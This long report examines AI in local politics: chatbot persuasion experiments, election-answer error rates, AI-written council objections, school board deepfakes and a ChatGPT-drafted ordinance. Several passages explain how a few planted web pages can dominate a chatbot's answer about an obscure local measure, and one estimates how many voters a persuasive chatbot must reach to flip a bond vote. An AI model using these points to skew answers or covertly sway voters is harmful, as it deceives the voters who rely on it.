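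The researchers contacted participants again an average of 41 days after the conversation, and 84% responded. Those whose preferences had shifted still showed about 34% of the change, or about a quarter if everyone who did not respond is assumed to have lost the whole effect. But a simple comparison of people who had talked to the Harris AI with those who had talked to the Trump AI found a remaining difference of less than one point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The original effect was so small that a third of it is hard to detect, even with almost 2,000 people.

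The evidence on issues is stronger. In the British study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, or about 3 to 4 points, remained after a month. By comparison, the effect of television advertisements for Rick Perry vanished within a week.

### From points to votes

A strong opponent of Question 4 who moved from 10 to 25 would still have voted no. Shifts among people near the middle matter much more, so the 22.7-point gap in that group is the most politically important result in the Massachusetts experiment.

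In the candidate experiments, Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, talking with an AI that argued for Harris raised the share choosing her by 2.1 percentage points, and talking with one that argued for Trump raised his share by 1.4. In Canada, the increases were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. Their analysis of vote choice doesn't cover Question 4, so any estimate of how many votes the AI could have changed there is a guess.

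Suppose 4,000 people vote on a local bond, and it is heading for a win by 2,100 to 1,900. Each voter who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so 101 switches would defeat it. The number of voters a campaign must reach depends on the net share of them who switch:

| Net share who switch | Similar to | Voters to reach | Share of all who vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | AI for Harris, United States | 5,050 | More than everyone |
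| 3.2% | Average field experiment on ballot measures | 3,157 | 79% |
| 5% | AI for Carney, Canada | 2,020 | 51% |
| 7.2% | AI for Poilievre, Canada | 1,403 | 35% |

The comparisons with Canada are generous because some of those gains came from people who had been undecided or had favoured a third party. Winning over such a person adds one vote without taking one from the other side.

At a 5% switching rate, the campaign must reach about half of all voters to overcome a 5-point margin, whether in a town or a state. In this town, that is about 2,000 people, which a small group with a modest budget could try to contact. In a state where 3 million people vote, it would be 1.5 million.

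A campaign would also have to reach people who will vote. If 20% of the town's 20,000 registered voters turn out, a campaign that contacted them at random would need to reach about 10,100 to find 2,020 who vote. Records of who voted in past elections would help narrow the list.

Opponents of the bond could instead turn out sympathetic people who would otherwise stay home. They would need 201 extra votes, since a new voter adds one vote without taking one from the other side. If 5% of these non-voters turned out after a conversation, opponents would need to talk with 4,020 of them, twice as many people as in the plan to change minds. But these people already agree and may be more willing to talk.

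There is some evidence that talking with an AI could affect turnout. In the American experiment, among supporters who were not already certain to vote, those who talked with the AI arguing for their own candidate rated their chance of voting 4 to 5 points higher than those who talked with the AI arguing for the opponent. The attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no significant effect. The results in Canada and Poland were less consistent, and people who tell a survey that they will vote often don't.

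### Getting voters into the conversation

All of these calculations assume that people will talk to the AI. The researchers recruited people who had signed up for paid surveys, and nearly all of them finished. In the presidential experiment, 94% of those who completed the opening questions also completed the conversation. In the British study, participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average.

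People seem happy to continue a political conversation with an AI once they have started, but getting them to start is probably harder. A resident who throws away a leaflet about the sewer bond is unlikely to spend nine minutes discussing it with a campaign's chatbot. In their replies to referees, the researchers call getting people to start "a major challenge", particularly with people on the opposing side, whose views shifted most in the candidate experiments.

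Suppose opponents of the bond send all 4,000 voters a link to a chatbot, and 5% of them, or 200 people, use it. If 5% of those people switch, the campaign gains 10 of the 101 votes it needs. If the chatbot were three times as persuasive, the campaign would gain 30. To gain all 101, it would need more than half of the 200 to switch.

A leaflet might well change more minds than a chatbot. In the British study, a written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model, so a chatbot would need more than about two-thirds as many users as the leaflet had readers to persuade more people. For many local campaigns, AI may be most useful for writing the leaflet, which can be sent at little extra cost to people who would never open a chat.

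The experiments also removed most of people's reasons for suspicion. In the presidential study, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, although they had instructed it to take a side. A chatbot sponsored by the bond's opponents would lose that advantage if it disclosed its sponsor, but could otherwise keep it until someone found out.

Vargiu and Nai add that real campaigns contain many competing messages and that people can ignore any of them. They put the usual effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. Experiments may find larger effects partly because paid participants read the argument, reply to it and give an opinion minutes later. The effect could shrink less in a real vote on a local measure with no organised opposition, but people also have less reason to pay attention.

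No one has checked whether participants in the candidate experiments voted differently. The researchers told them before the election what the AI had been doing, to avoid influencing its result.

Some voters will ask a chatbot they already use about a measure on their ballot. Nobody has to recruit or pay them, and they may have few firm opinions about the measure. A local campaign doesn't control that chatbot, so its best chance of affecting the answer is through the web pages the chatbot finds.

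## What voters find when they look up a local question

A resident who first notices a school bond a week before the vote may check the local paper, a search engine, or a chatbot. Search engines and chatbots draw on local newspapers, many of which have closed.

### Places without local news

In October 2026, 238 US counties, or about one in 13, had no local source of news, according to an annual count by Northwestern University's journalism school cited in *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2026). Nearly three newspapers a week closed over the previous year, leaving 26 more counties without local news, most of them in the Midwest. That was the largest one-year rise in at least five years of records. The year before, the total rose by seven (Medill Local News Initiative, 2025).

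Newspaper closures left a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois, across five counties, with essentially no local journalism. One publisher, Paddock Publications, shut more than a dozen papers in June 2026, five months before the midterm elections. A resident there who wanted to know what a school bond would pay for had to rely on the school district, neighbours or the internet.

Far more voters depend on a single outlet. In 2025, another 1,524 counties, nearly half of the national total, had only one news source left, and that source may not cover every bond measure in a county with many towns and school districts. Web-only local news sites are multiplying, and Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) describes many of them as thriving, but the 238 counties without a local news source have none of these sites.

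These counts measure the supply of news, not its effect on votes. Comparing turnout in counties with and without a paper would not isolate that effect, because a town that loses its paper may also be losing jobs and residents, and either could lower turnout. A better test would follow similar towns over several elections and compare those that lost their paper with those that kept it.

Voters may also be easier to persuade after their local newspaper closes. If no newspaper has reported on a bond, a leaflet may be the first thing a voter reads about it, and she has no other account to compare it with.

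### How many voters ask AI

Surveys differ widely on how many Americans use AI to learn about elections. In mid-October, 8% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they were doing so (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Caucus AI found in May that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). In a third survey, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information (cited in Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*).

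The wording of the survey questions probably explains much of the gap. Pew asked about chatbots and a single year's elections, while the highest figure may include earlier elections and the AI summaries that appear above search results. Pew's figure is the best guide to how many people deliberately ask a chatbot about a particular vote.

Pew's figure was 4% among adults aged 50 and over and 11% among younger adults, and local electorates tend to be old. Suppose 8% of the 275 people who voted on Glocester's budget, or 22 people, had asked a chatbot about it. The budget would have passed even if all 22 had switched from yes to no because of its answers.

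But people also read AI answers they did not ask for. About 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). That figure covers searches of all kinds, and summaries do not always appear for election questions. In February 2026, during States United's tests, Google began replacing many of its written answers about elections with a list of links. The written answers returned on some later dates, then disappeared again. A resident who searches for a local bond measure may therefore see a written answer one day and only links another.

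*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that among those who used chatbots this way, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all adults. None of these categories separates ballot measures from candidates.

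Fact-checking may be the most important use of chatbots for voters considering a local measure. A resident who doubts a leaflet's claim about the cost of a bond can ask a chatbot, and she may not check anywhere else if no newspaper has covered the bond. The chatbot would protect her from a misleading leaflet if it answered correctly, but it could make the leaflet more convincing if it was wrong.

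### How often the answers are wrong

Researchers and journalists tested chatbots many times before the 2026 midterms, mostly on voting rules and on candidates for state and federal office:

- States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voter questions in two rounds, several months apart.
- de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put 15 voter questions for each of ten states to six models, with web search switched on.
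- Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races.
- Schaul and Duncan, of The Washington Post, asked six chatbots for voter guides, using addresses in every US county.
- Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, as Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports.

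| Test | Date in 2025 or 2026 | What the researchers checked | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September and October 2025 | Voting rules and candidates, six states | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | January and February 2026 | Voting rules and candidates, three states | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | News questions about elections | Nearly 36% |
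| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules, ten states, in English | 12% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Voting rules | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | The congressional district of an address | 22% of guides that named one |

The range is wide because the tests differed in difficulty and in what counted as an error. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with changing or disputed election rules, where out-of-date answers were more likely. They counted both outdated and false answers as errors, and asked each question once. In two responses, Meta's chatbot gave the wrong date for Election Day.

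States United's rate of zero is good news about accuracy, but it doesn't count omissions. In the same round, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor in 88.9% of its answers. Most of the problems involved Arizona, where at least nine people were running and others could still enter. De la Fuente and colleagues found that a further 16% of answers were correct but left out something a voter needed. An answer about a bond could similarly give the amount of the loan but leave out the tax increase that would repay it.

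Accuracy also varied widely between chatbots. In Gardner's October sample, Claude's answers on voting rules were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. About 5.9% of the answers in the sample could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, show up to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

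Spanish speakers got less help than English speakers. When Gardner's researchers asked the same voting questions in both languages, 14% of the English attempts and 32% of the Spanish ones ended in a refusal, an error or no answer. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Small towns that publish notices only in English probably make the problem worse.

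The voter guides came closest to testing how accurately a chatbot describes a local ballot. About 41% of the guides named the right congressional district, 11% named the wrong one and 48% named none. Every voter has a race for the House of Representatives, so the district is among the easiest things to check. School and water districts have their own boundaries, and a chatbot that puts an address in the wrong congressional district could just as easily describe another district's school bond.

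Some of the companies have since tried to fix these problems. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a link between ChatGPT and Democracy Works, a group that compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with election officials. Anthropic announced a similar partnership. These partnerships should help a resident find her polling place, but they were not designed to explain what a sewer bond would pay for. Schaul and Duncan found significant errors even with the partnerships in place. After the Post contacted the companies, Amazon paused its Alexa assistant's voter guides, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT handled such requests.

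No audit seems to have measured chatbots' error rates on local measures separately. The nearest evidence is about state measures. Ash and colleagues gave a chatbot called BallotBot the official guide to California's November 2024 initiatives, and its users answered in-depth questions better than people with an ordinary voter guide. Chatbots can evidently explain a measure well if they have a good document to work from, but many towns publish little beyond the wording of the question.

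### Questions with few web pages

A chatbot with web search writes its answer from the pages it finds and what it learned in training. Its training material includes thousands of articles about a presidential candidate, which make a new false claim about the candidate easier to recognise. It probably includes nothing about a town's sewer bond, so the answer depends on the few pages the search finds, and the chatbot has little to check them against.

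A chatbot is more likely to read a false page when there are few genuine pages on the same question. Suppose it reads ten pages before it answers, about as many as ChatGPT linked to per answer in States United's tests. If someone adds one false page to 500 genuine ones about a candidate's tax plan, a random choice of ten would include it about 2% of the time. If someone adds one to three genuine pages about the sewer bond, the chatbot reads all four, and the false page is a quarter of its evidence. Someone would have to add about 167 false pages on the tax plan to reach the same share.

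Real search engines tend to favour established sites, which makes results about the tax plan even harder to distort. The only established site covering a sewer bond may be the town's own, which often gives the legal wording but not the arguments on each side.

De la Fuente and colleagues call topics with little authoritative information "data voids". Earlier research by their organisation, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, showed that people can influence chatbots' answers by targeting such topics.

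Something similar can happen by accident. When Schaul and Duncan asked ChatGPT for a voter guide for an address in Burke County, Georgia, it cited myvotega.com, a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had put the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he told the Post. He corrected the page.

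If one person's test site can change an answer about a congressional district, a single page could change an answer about a bond that hardly anyone else has written about. The Burke County mistake was easy to prove and correct, but a slanted account of how a bond would affect house prices is harder to disprove. The few people who know enough to recognize the slant may never see the answer.

Chatbots also often relied on larger AI-written sites. One of the sites they cited most was the Ballot Brief, which is run by a former executive of the video company Rumble and produced largely with AI tools. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, says that it draws on official sources and that accuracy is extremely important to him. The number of times chatbots cite such a site is a poor measure of how many voters visit it. The site may reach far more people through chatbots' answers than through its own pages,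 and readers who don't open the link won't learn who wrote it.

A partisan group could also make its website look like a local newspaper. In a county that has lost its real paper, both residents and chatbots would have little to compare it with.

Chatbots have done well in tests with deliberate falsehoods on subjects that get more coverage than local questions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) used 30 questions that reporters and the monitoring company NewsGuard wrote from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots handled them surprisingly well, though some AI search summaries did worse. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false claims about state elections, no model agreed with the claim more than 4% of the time.

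Leading chatbots did worse a year earlier. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that they repeated false claims in 35% of answers about the news, up from 18% the year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The models have improved a great deal since then, but the tests used different questions, so the actual improvement may be larger or smaller than the difference in scores.

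Journalists and officials have often already rebutted false stories about foreign affairs or voting machines, so a chatbot can find the rebuttals. Better models will probably give less weight to a single unfamiliar website, but they still can't cite a correction to a false local story if nobody has written one.

The loss of local newspapers makes such corrections less likely because chatbots rely on local reporting, especially when a question is contentious. In Gardner's audit, local and regional news provided 17% of all citations, compared with 10.8% for national news. On questions that repeated attacks on candidates, the local share rose to 31%, while the share from reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% to 4%. Partisan outlets' share also rose on these questions, but only to 8.3%.

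Those figures come from some of the country's closest races for governor and Congress, which reporters cover heavily. For a bond measure in a county with no newspaper, the chatbot must draw on other sources. A simple way to test whether this matters would be to use the Post's guides to compare error rates in the 238 counties without local news with those elsewhere.

Political campaigns have noticed that chatbots repeat what they find. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm on how voters use chatbots and how campaigns can adapt. Campaign websites made up only 4.6% of the citations in Gardner's audit. But a campaign's website might be one of three or four pages about a local measure, and it could shape a chatbot's answer even if everything on it were true.

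### From an answer to a vote

This evidence shows what voters see, but not how many of them change their votes. The persuasion experiments come closer to measuring that, but the researchers told the AI to argue for one side, while companies usually want their ordinary chatbots to be neutral.

Chatbots sometimes recommend candidates. Bot Mutiny describes a test in which NPR got four of five chatbots to produce lists of candidates to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised a voter to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Voters may be more willing to follow a recommendation they asked for than one in an unwanted leaflet, but neither report measured how many people followed the chatbots' advice.

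Different people can also get different answers. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology team studying this considered it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If chatbots make unrelated mistakes, some will help a bond measure and others will hurt it, so their effects on the vote total will partly cancel. But a false page that many answers draw on would push them all in the same direction.

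Even then, the number of people who ask limits the damage. In the earlier example of a bond heading for a win by 2,100 votes to 1,900, opponents needed 101 people to switch. If 8% of the 4,000 voters asked a chatbot about the bond, nearly a third of those 320 people would have to switch. At the 5% rate from Lin and colleagues' experiment in Canada, only 16 would switch.

AI summaries could reach many more voters, and the person behind the false page would not have to contact any of them. If 60% of the voters read a slanted summary about the bond and 5% of those readers switched from yes to no, the bond would lose 120 votes and fail. Both assumptions are generous, since many voters will never search for the bond, and a few sentences are unlikely to persuade as well as a conversation.

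## School boards and councils: how a few voices sway a small body

In the earlier example, opponents of a bond needed 101 voters to switch sides, but on a seven-member school board, four members can vote to close a school. They usually decide after hearing from a few residents.

### How members judge public opinion

Council and school board members seldom have a poll to consult. They listen to speakers at meetings, read emails, receive petitions and look at local social media groups. Almost half of mayors chose neighbourhood meetings as one of their top two ways of learning constituents' views, according to Einstein (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*

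In February 2026, parents in Bend, Oregon, packed a school board meeting to object to screens and AI tools in classrooms. They brought a letter and had gathered over a thousand signatures in about three weeks, OPB's *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (2026) reports. The board could reasonably conclude from the turnout and petition that many parents were worried, but not how many others disagreed or had no view.

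Organisers are often behind the speakers and the emails. CapRadio's *Here's how Sacramento advocacy groups rally people to give public comments* (2023) describes groups that recruit volunteers to speak at hearings, where many begin by naming their organisation. Board members in Louisville, Kentucky, had less information about the source when emails from an unidentified website flooded their inboxes during a superintendent search. WDRB's *JCPS board members flooded with emails from mystery website amid superintendent search* reports that one member called it an apparent attempt to pressure or harass the board. There is no indication that AI wrote the emails.

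There is little direct evidence on how accurately local officials estimate public opinion, but more on whether their decisions match the comments they hear. The political scientist Alexander Sahn collected data on 963 public hearings in San Francisco between 1998 and 2022, according to California YIMBY's *Stacking the Deck* (2022). Projects that drew more favourable comments were more likely to win approval from the planning commission. California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing, acknowledges that this doesn't prove the comments caused the approvals. Some projects may have won both favourable comments and approval because they were good projects.

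Few council votes are close enough for public comments to change the result by swaying one member. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities from 2015 to 2024 and found that 87% of votes were unanimous and only about 1% of motions failed. If speakers change decisions, they probably do so mostly before the vote, when staff are drafting a proposal or members are deciding whether it is worth fighting over. Land use is the most likely exception, because nearly 4% of land use items ended in a vote that one member could have tied or reversed, the highest share of any topic.

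### Who speaks and who votes

Martin and Venugopal also matched speakers' names to voter and property records. The speakers differed from other registered voters in the same cities:

| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Democrats | 53.7% | 48.2% |
| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |

Voters are older and whiter than the population as a whole, so the gap between speakers and all residents is probably wider than the gap between speakers and voters. But the matching worked less well for people with names of African origin, which may slightly exaggerate the racial gap.

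Only about one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a council meeting in a given year. Just over a quarter of speakers came back at least once, and these regulars made 62% of all appearances. The median meeting had 12 speakers from the public, so a council might typically hear from seven regulars and five people who spoke only once. Ten extra speakers would nearly double the total at such a meeting.

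Officials can't easily correct for the skew, because its effect on opinion varies by place. In the Boston suburbs, Einstein found that speakers overwhelmingly opposed new housing, far more than the general public did. In California, comments clearly in favour of development outnumbered those clearly against it by about 24,500 to 13,100. That count includes comments from developers and their representatives, so ordinary residents may have been less favourable.

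The California study doesn't cover school boards. Their elections also favour older people, as Shepardson and colleagues found in North Carolina. Both the speakers and the election results can therefore mislead a board member who wants to know what parents think.

Even so, elections probably give a better picture of the community than meetings do. Sanchez suggests that voters may resemble the community more than speakers at meetings do, and points out that election officials check registration and count each vote once. The California figures give this some support. The white share of speakers was about 16 points higher than that of registered voters, while nationally the white share of people who voted in 2022 was about 7 points higher than that of adult citizens. The two comparisons use different baselines, so they are only a rough guide.

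School boards and councils already give most of their attention to a small and unusual group of people. AI could improve this by helping people who now stay away to take part, even if some of them send letters they could not have written alone.

### Help for people who would otherwise stay silent

Martin and Venugopal use a simple model of why people speak at meetings. A resident speaks if the expected effect on policy, plus the satisfaction of being heard, outweighs the burden. That burden includes finding a free evening and childcare, as well as understanding the proposal and working out what to say about it. AI can make the last two much easier.

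Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a nearby building into a mosque. They then created Objector, an AI service for other UK residents who want to object to planning applications near their homes. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on AI and public participation, quotes a description of how the service works. Objector scans the application for possible grounds for objection and ranks each one as high, medium or low impact. It then produces letters, speeches for the planning committee and videos meant to "influence councillors".

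The full set of materials costs £45, according to Out-Law News. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* quotes Hannah George as saying the service "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford planning consultants. A rival sells AI-written objection letters for £99.

Her argument is good. A developer can pay professionals to prepare an application, while a neighbour may have to learn planning policy after work. Without help, the neighbour might write an angry letter about the view from her kitchen and never mention the access road that would give the council a reason to refuse. An AI system could tell her which of her concerns the council can consider, and the objection would still be her own.

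People who find writing or speaking difficult could benefit even more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says AI help in drafting comments and preparing testimony may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. Peters's *Drowning in AI tide* quotes Britain's Local Government Ombudsman, who handles complaints about councils, as saying that AI can help people "who might otherwise struggle to put their concerns into words". It also quotes a spokesperson for the ministry responsible for local government, who calls easier contact with councils "a good thing".

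Mellissa Braham, associate director of the National School Public Relations Association, advises American schools against discouraging parents from using AI to write to officials, because that would only make parents angrier. She suggests that schools instead explain how to get in touch and what reply to expect (Prothero, 2025, *Did This Parent Hire a Lawyer?*).

AI can also help residents find out what others have said. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) built VoicesView, a tool that finds comments from past council meetings and summarises them with links to the recordings. They tested it with 72 residents of Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Seattle. The share who correctly answered a question about how council meetings work rose from 53% to 74%. The share who felt heard by local government rose from 28% to 46%, a net gain of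 about 13 people.

A resident who knows how public comment works is better able to take part, but the study doesn't show whether anyone went on to speak. The increase in feeling heard is harder to interpret because neither city's council had done anything different.

The best evidence on whether AI would make participants more representative comes from an earlier attempt to make participation easier. During the pandemic, 96 of the 115 California cities let people comment live by phone or video, and 61 later stopped. Martin and Venugopal estimate that ending remote comment reduced the number of speakers by about two per meeting, compared with a pre-pandemic average of 16, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The mix of speakers didn't clearly change either.

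Cities varied around that average. Where speakers had tended to be older, ending remote comment lowered their average age by 3.6 years, apparently because some older people had relied on it. The average age seems to have risen where speakers had been younger. In cities with more speakers per resident, the racial gap was no smaller and the age gap tended to be larger, though women's share of speakers was closer to their share of voters.

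Making participation easier can thus bring in more people without making the group more representative. AI might do better because it removes a different obstacle. Pew found that younger adults are also more likely to use AI for election information. If the same holds for letters to a council, AI would help an age group that is now underrepresented at meetings. Data on who uses services like Objector would settle the question, but none seem to be public.

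Objector also helps only opponents of a development. A renter who would like to live in the proposed flats gets nothing from it, and in places like the Boston suburbs, opponents of housing already dominate the meetings. A similar service for supporters would be just as easy to build.

### Longer letters and more of them

A long, well-argued letter used to show that someone cared enough to spend an evening writing it. Officials can no longer assume this, and the number of letters is also a less reliable guide to how many people are behind them.

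Peters reports that a confirmed AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester in 2025. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, from Longwall, a newsletter critical of the trend, describes a resident of the English Midlands who sent more than 500 apparently AI-generated emails objecting to new homes. They included an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. Counting names instead of emails would have shown councillors that these objections all came from one person.

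RICS Land Journal, a magazine for surveyors, reports that the number of objections carries significant political weight with councillors even when the letters have little substance. If so, bulk objections could affect a decision even when their arguments alone would not. They also make genuine letters easier to miss.

Lawyers in Local Government, a British professional body, says that many councils are considering limiting the length of submissions or asking residents to explain their concerns aloud. A length limit seems harmless, since few people need 160 pages. Requiring people to explain in person would be riskier, because it would favour those who already find it easy to attend. Councils can also use AI to sort the responses. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that this helped planners in a British government pilot handle large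 volumes of comments on local plans, but that officers still had to check the results.

Prothero (2025), in *Schools Are Fielding Complaints Generated by AI. How You Can Tell*, reports a nationally representative US survey in which 6% of educators were certain that a parent or student had used AI to write a complaint to or about them. District leaders, who have authority over policy, were much more likely to report this than teachers (19% versus 2%). Three-quarters of educators said that, as far as they knew, it had never happened to them.

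Their guesses may include both false alarms and misses. Many relied on clues such as long dashes, legal terms or an unusually polished style, which a careful parent might produce without AI. An AI-written letter that lacked those features would probably go unnoticed.

The clearest harm so far is lost time. Kenny Rodrequez, a superintendent near Kansas City, Missouri, told Prothero that a complaint that once took 15 minutes could now take three to four hours of staff time, plus lawyers' fees. Board members in the district have received such complaints too. They often list every law the district might have broken, including many unrelated to the parent's problem. Rodrequez invites the parents to meet in person, which he finds quicker and better for the relationship.

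A case in New York City comes closer to misrepresenting public opinion. In May 2025, soon after DeWitt Clinton High School announced a new phone policy, its principal, Pierre Orbe, received a legalistic email from someone claiming to be an unhappy parent. A similar email arrived in June from another supposed parent. Neither name matched the school's records, and neither sender answered his replies. Orbe never learned whether they were parents, students or a single person using two names.

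He spent about two weeks on his response but says he would have told anyone else the same thing in substance. Checking names against school records gave him a reason for doubt. The check would not have helped if the sender had used real parents' names, as someone did with residents' names in emails to commissioners in North Carolina.

### Faked recordings and videos

In January 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. People shared it more than 27,000 times, demanded his removal and threatened him and his family (Education Week, 2024). Police concluded that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made the recording with AI, and arrested him on April 25 (GZERO Media, *Alleged AI crime rocks Maryland high school*).

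Darien later received four months in jail for disrupting school operations. He entered an Alford plea, meaning he acknowledged the evidence against him without directly admitting guilt, according to Newsday.

About three months passed between the posting and the arrest. If officials had fired Eiswert in the first week to satisfy the public, they would have punished him for something he never said. The angry parents who called for his removal were giving their honest opinion, so checking their identities would not have revealed that the recording was fake.

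A fake recording released just before a school board election could leave little time to correct it. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, a think tank, warned in The Alpena News' *AI high risk, high reward for low-profile campaigns* (2024) that low-profile contests often have fewer resources to correct misleading stories. A school board candidate may have no staff, and the district may have no newspaper to report that the recording is fake.

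Few cases of AI fakes in school board politics have been documented, and none shows that a fake changed a result. The best-known is from South-Western City Schools, a district of more than 20,000 students near Columbus, Ohio. A week before the November 2025 election, board president Chris Boso and two allies posted a video that used AI to animate photographs of their three opponents, who appeared to say that they didn't stand for the Pledge of Allegiance, wanted a million-percent raise for teachers and needed the votes of "crazy libs". WOSU's *AI-generated video sparks concerns in contentious South Western City Schools' election* (2025) reports that one of the opponents, Kelly Dillon, called the video defamation. Boso replied that it was labeled as AI-generated and was meant to convey the other side's views.

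The three people in the video won all three seats, according to WOSU's *Dillon, Alkire and Peterson win election for three seats* (2025). Ballotpedia's *South Western City Schools, Ohio, elections (2025)* lists 11,720 votes for Camile Peterson. The video may have backfired, had no effect, or even helped Boso's side a little. Its effect is impossible to isolate because the state Republican Party had mailed voters the same accusations.

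Two other disputes were milder:

- Shortly before the April 2026 school board election in the Lindbergh district of Missouri, someone posted an AI-generated image of the superintendent endorsing a candidate. Its maker called it an April Fools' joke, but some residents objected that the explanation was buried in the comments, according to The Call's *AI-generated image of Lindbergh superintendent endorsing BOE candidate sparks controversy online*.
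- In Charleston, South Carolina, Charleston City Paper describes an argument in 2026 over an AI-generated answer in school board politics. The complaint was that students could face punishment for doing something similar in their homework.

AI can also fake a candidate's supporters. In October 2026, Daniel Wong, the interim county judge (head of the county government) of Fort Bend County, Texas, was running for a full term. His campaign posted an AI-generated video of Black residents thanking him for help with jobs, food and bills. The campaign said a supporter had made the video and sent it in, and took it down after criticism. The maker reportedly claimed that the people depicted had consented, but Pedler (2026), in *Texas Republican judge faces backlash over AI endorsement video*, could not confirm this. One "supporter" wore a hat with Wong's name misspelled, a mistake that a more careful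 maker or a newer video model would probably have avoided.

### An ordinance written with ChatGPT

Public comment is one source of influence on a council. Another is the employee who writes the first draft.

Lee Spell is the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 residents. In late 2025 he heard talk of a possible data centre, and the city had no building standards for one. On December 23 he gave ChatGPT rules proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the council passed the ordinance three to none, with one member absent.

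Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including the standards for water and noise and the rules for testing generators. Before the vote, a council member praised it as "really good work" and admitted not knowing who had put it together.

The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the chatbot misled anyone, because California councils also pass nearly everything and their members usually agree. Small towns have good reason to borrow another county's rules, and Spell does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer or a grant writer. Without AI, Kingsland might have copied DeKalb's proposal with fewer changes, or had no standards when a developer arrived.

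But council members probably had no strong views on how often a data centre should test its generators. People without a strong view tend to accept the number they are given, and here a chatbot may have supplied it. ChatGPT's wording was already in the draft that reached the council, while a resident who wanted a stricter noise limit would have had to notice the draft, attend the meeting and persuade at least two members to change it.

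Nobody knows how common this is. Transformer's reporter sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments. Some refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few conversations. Kingsland's use of AI is visible mainly because Spell was unusually open and released his entire history of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies AI in local government at the University at Albany, told the reporter she sees public employees using AI output without reading it, reviewing it or adapting it to local conditions.

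## How agencies use the comments they receive

A town council can usually pass an ordinance like Kingsland's without giving written reasons for each number in it. A federal agency must explain its choices in writing and may have to defend them in court, so one letter that finds a mistake in a calculation can matter more to it than ten thousand identical letters.

### From proposal to court

Most federal regulations go through a procedure called notice and comment, which Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act:

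1. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.
2. It opens a docket and takes comments, often for 30 or 60 days. Anyone may send "data, views, or arguments".
3. Staff or contractors sort the comments. They split long letters into separate points and pass each point to someone who knows the subject.
4. Staff draft replies to the significant points, and the agency decides whether to change the rule.
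5. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, or drops the proposal.
6. People affected by the rule can sue, and a court can block it if the agency acted unreasonably.

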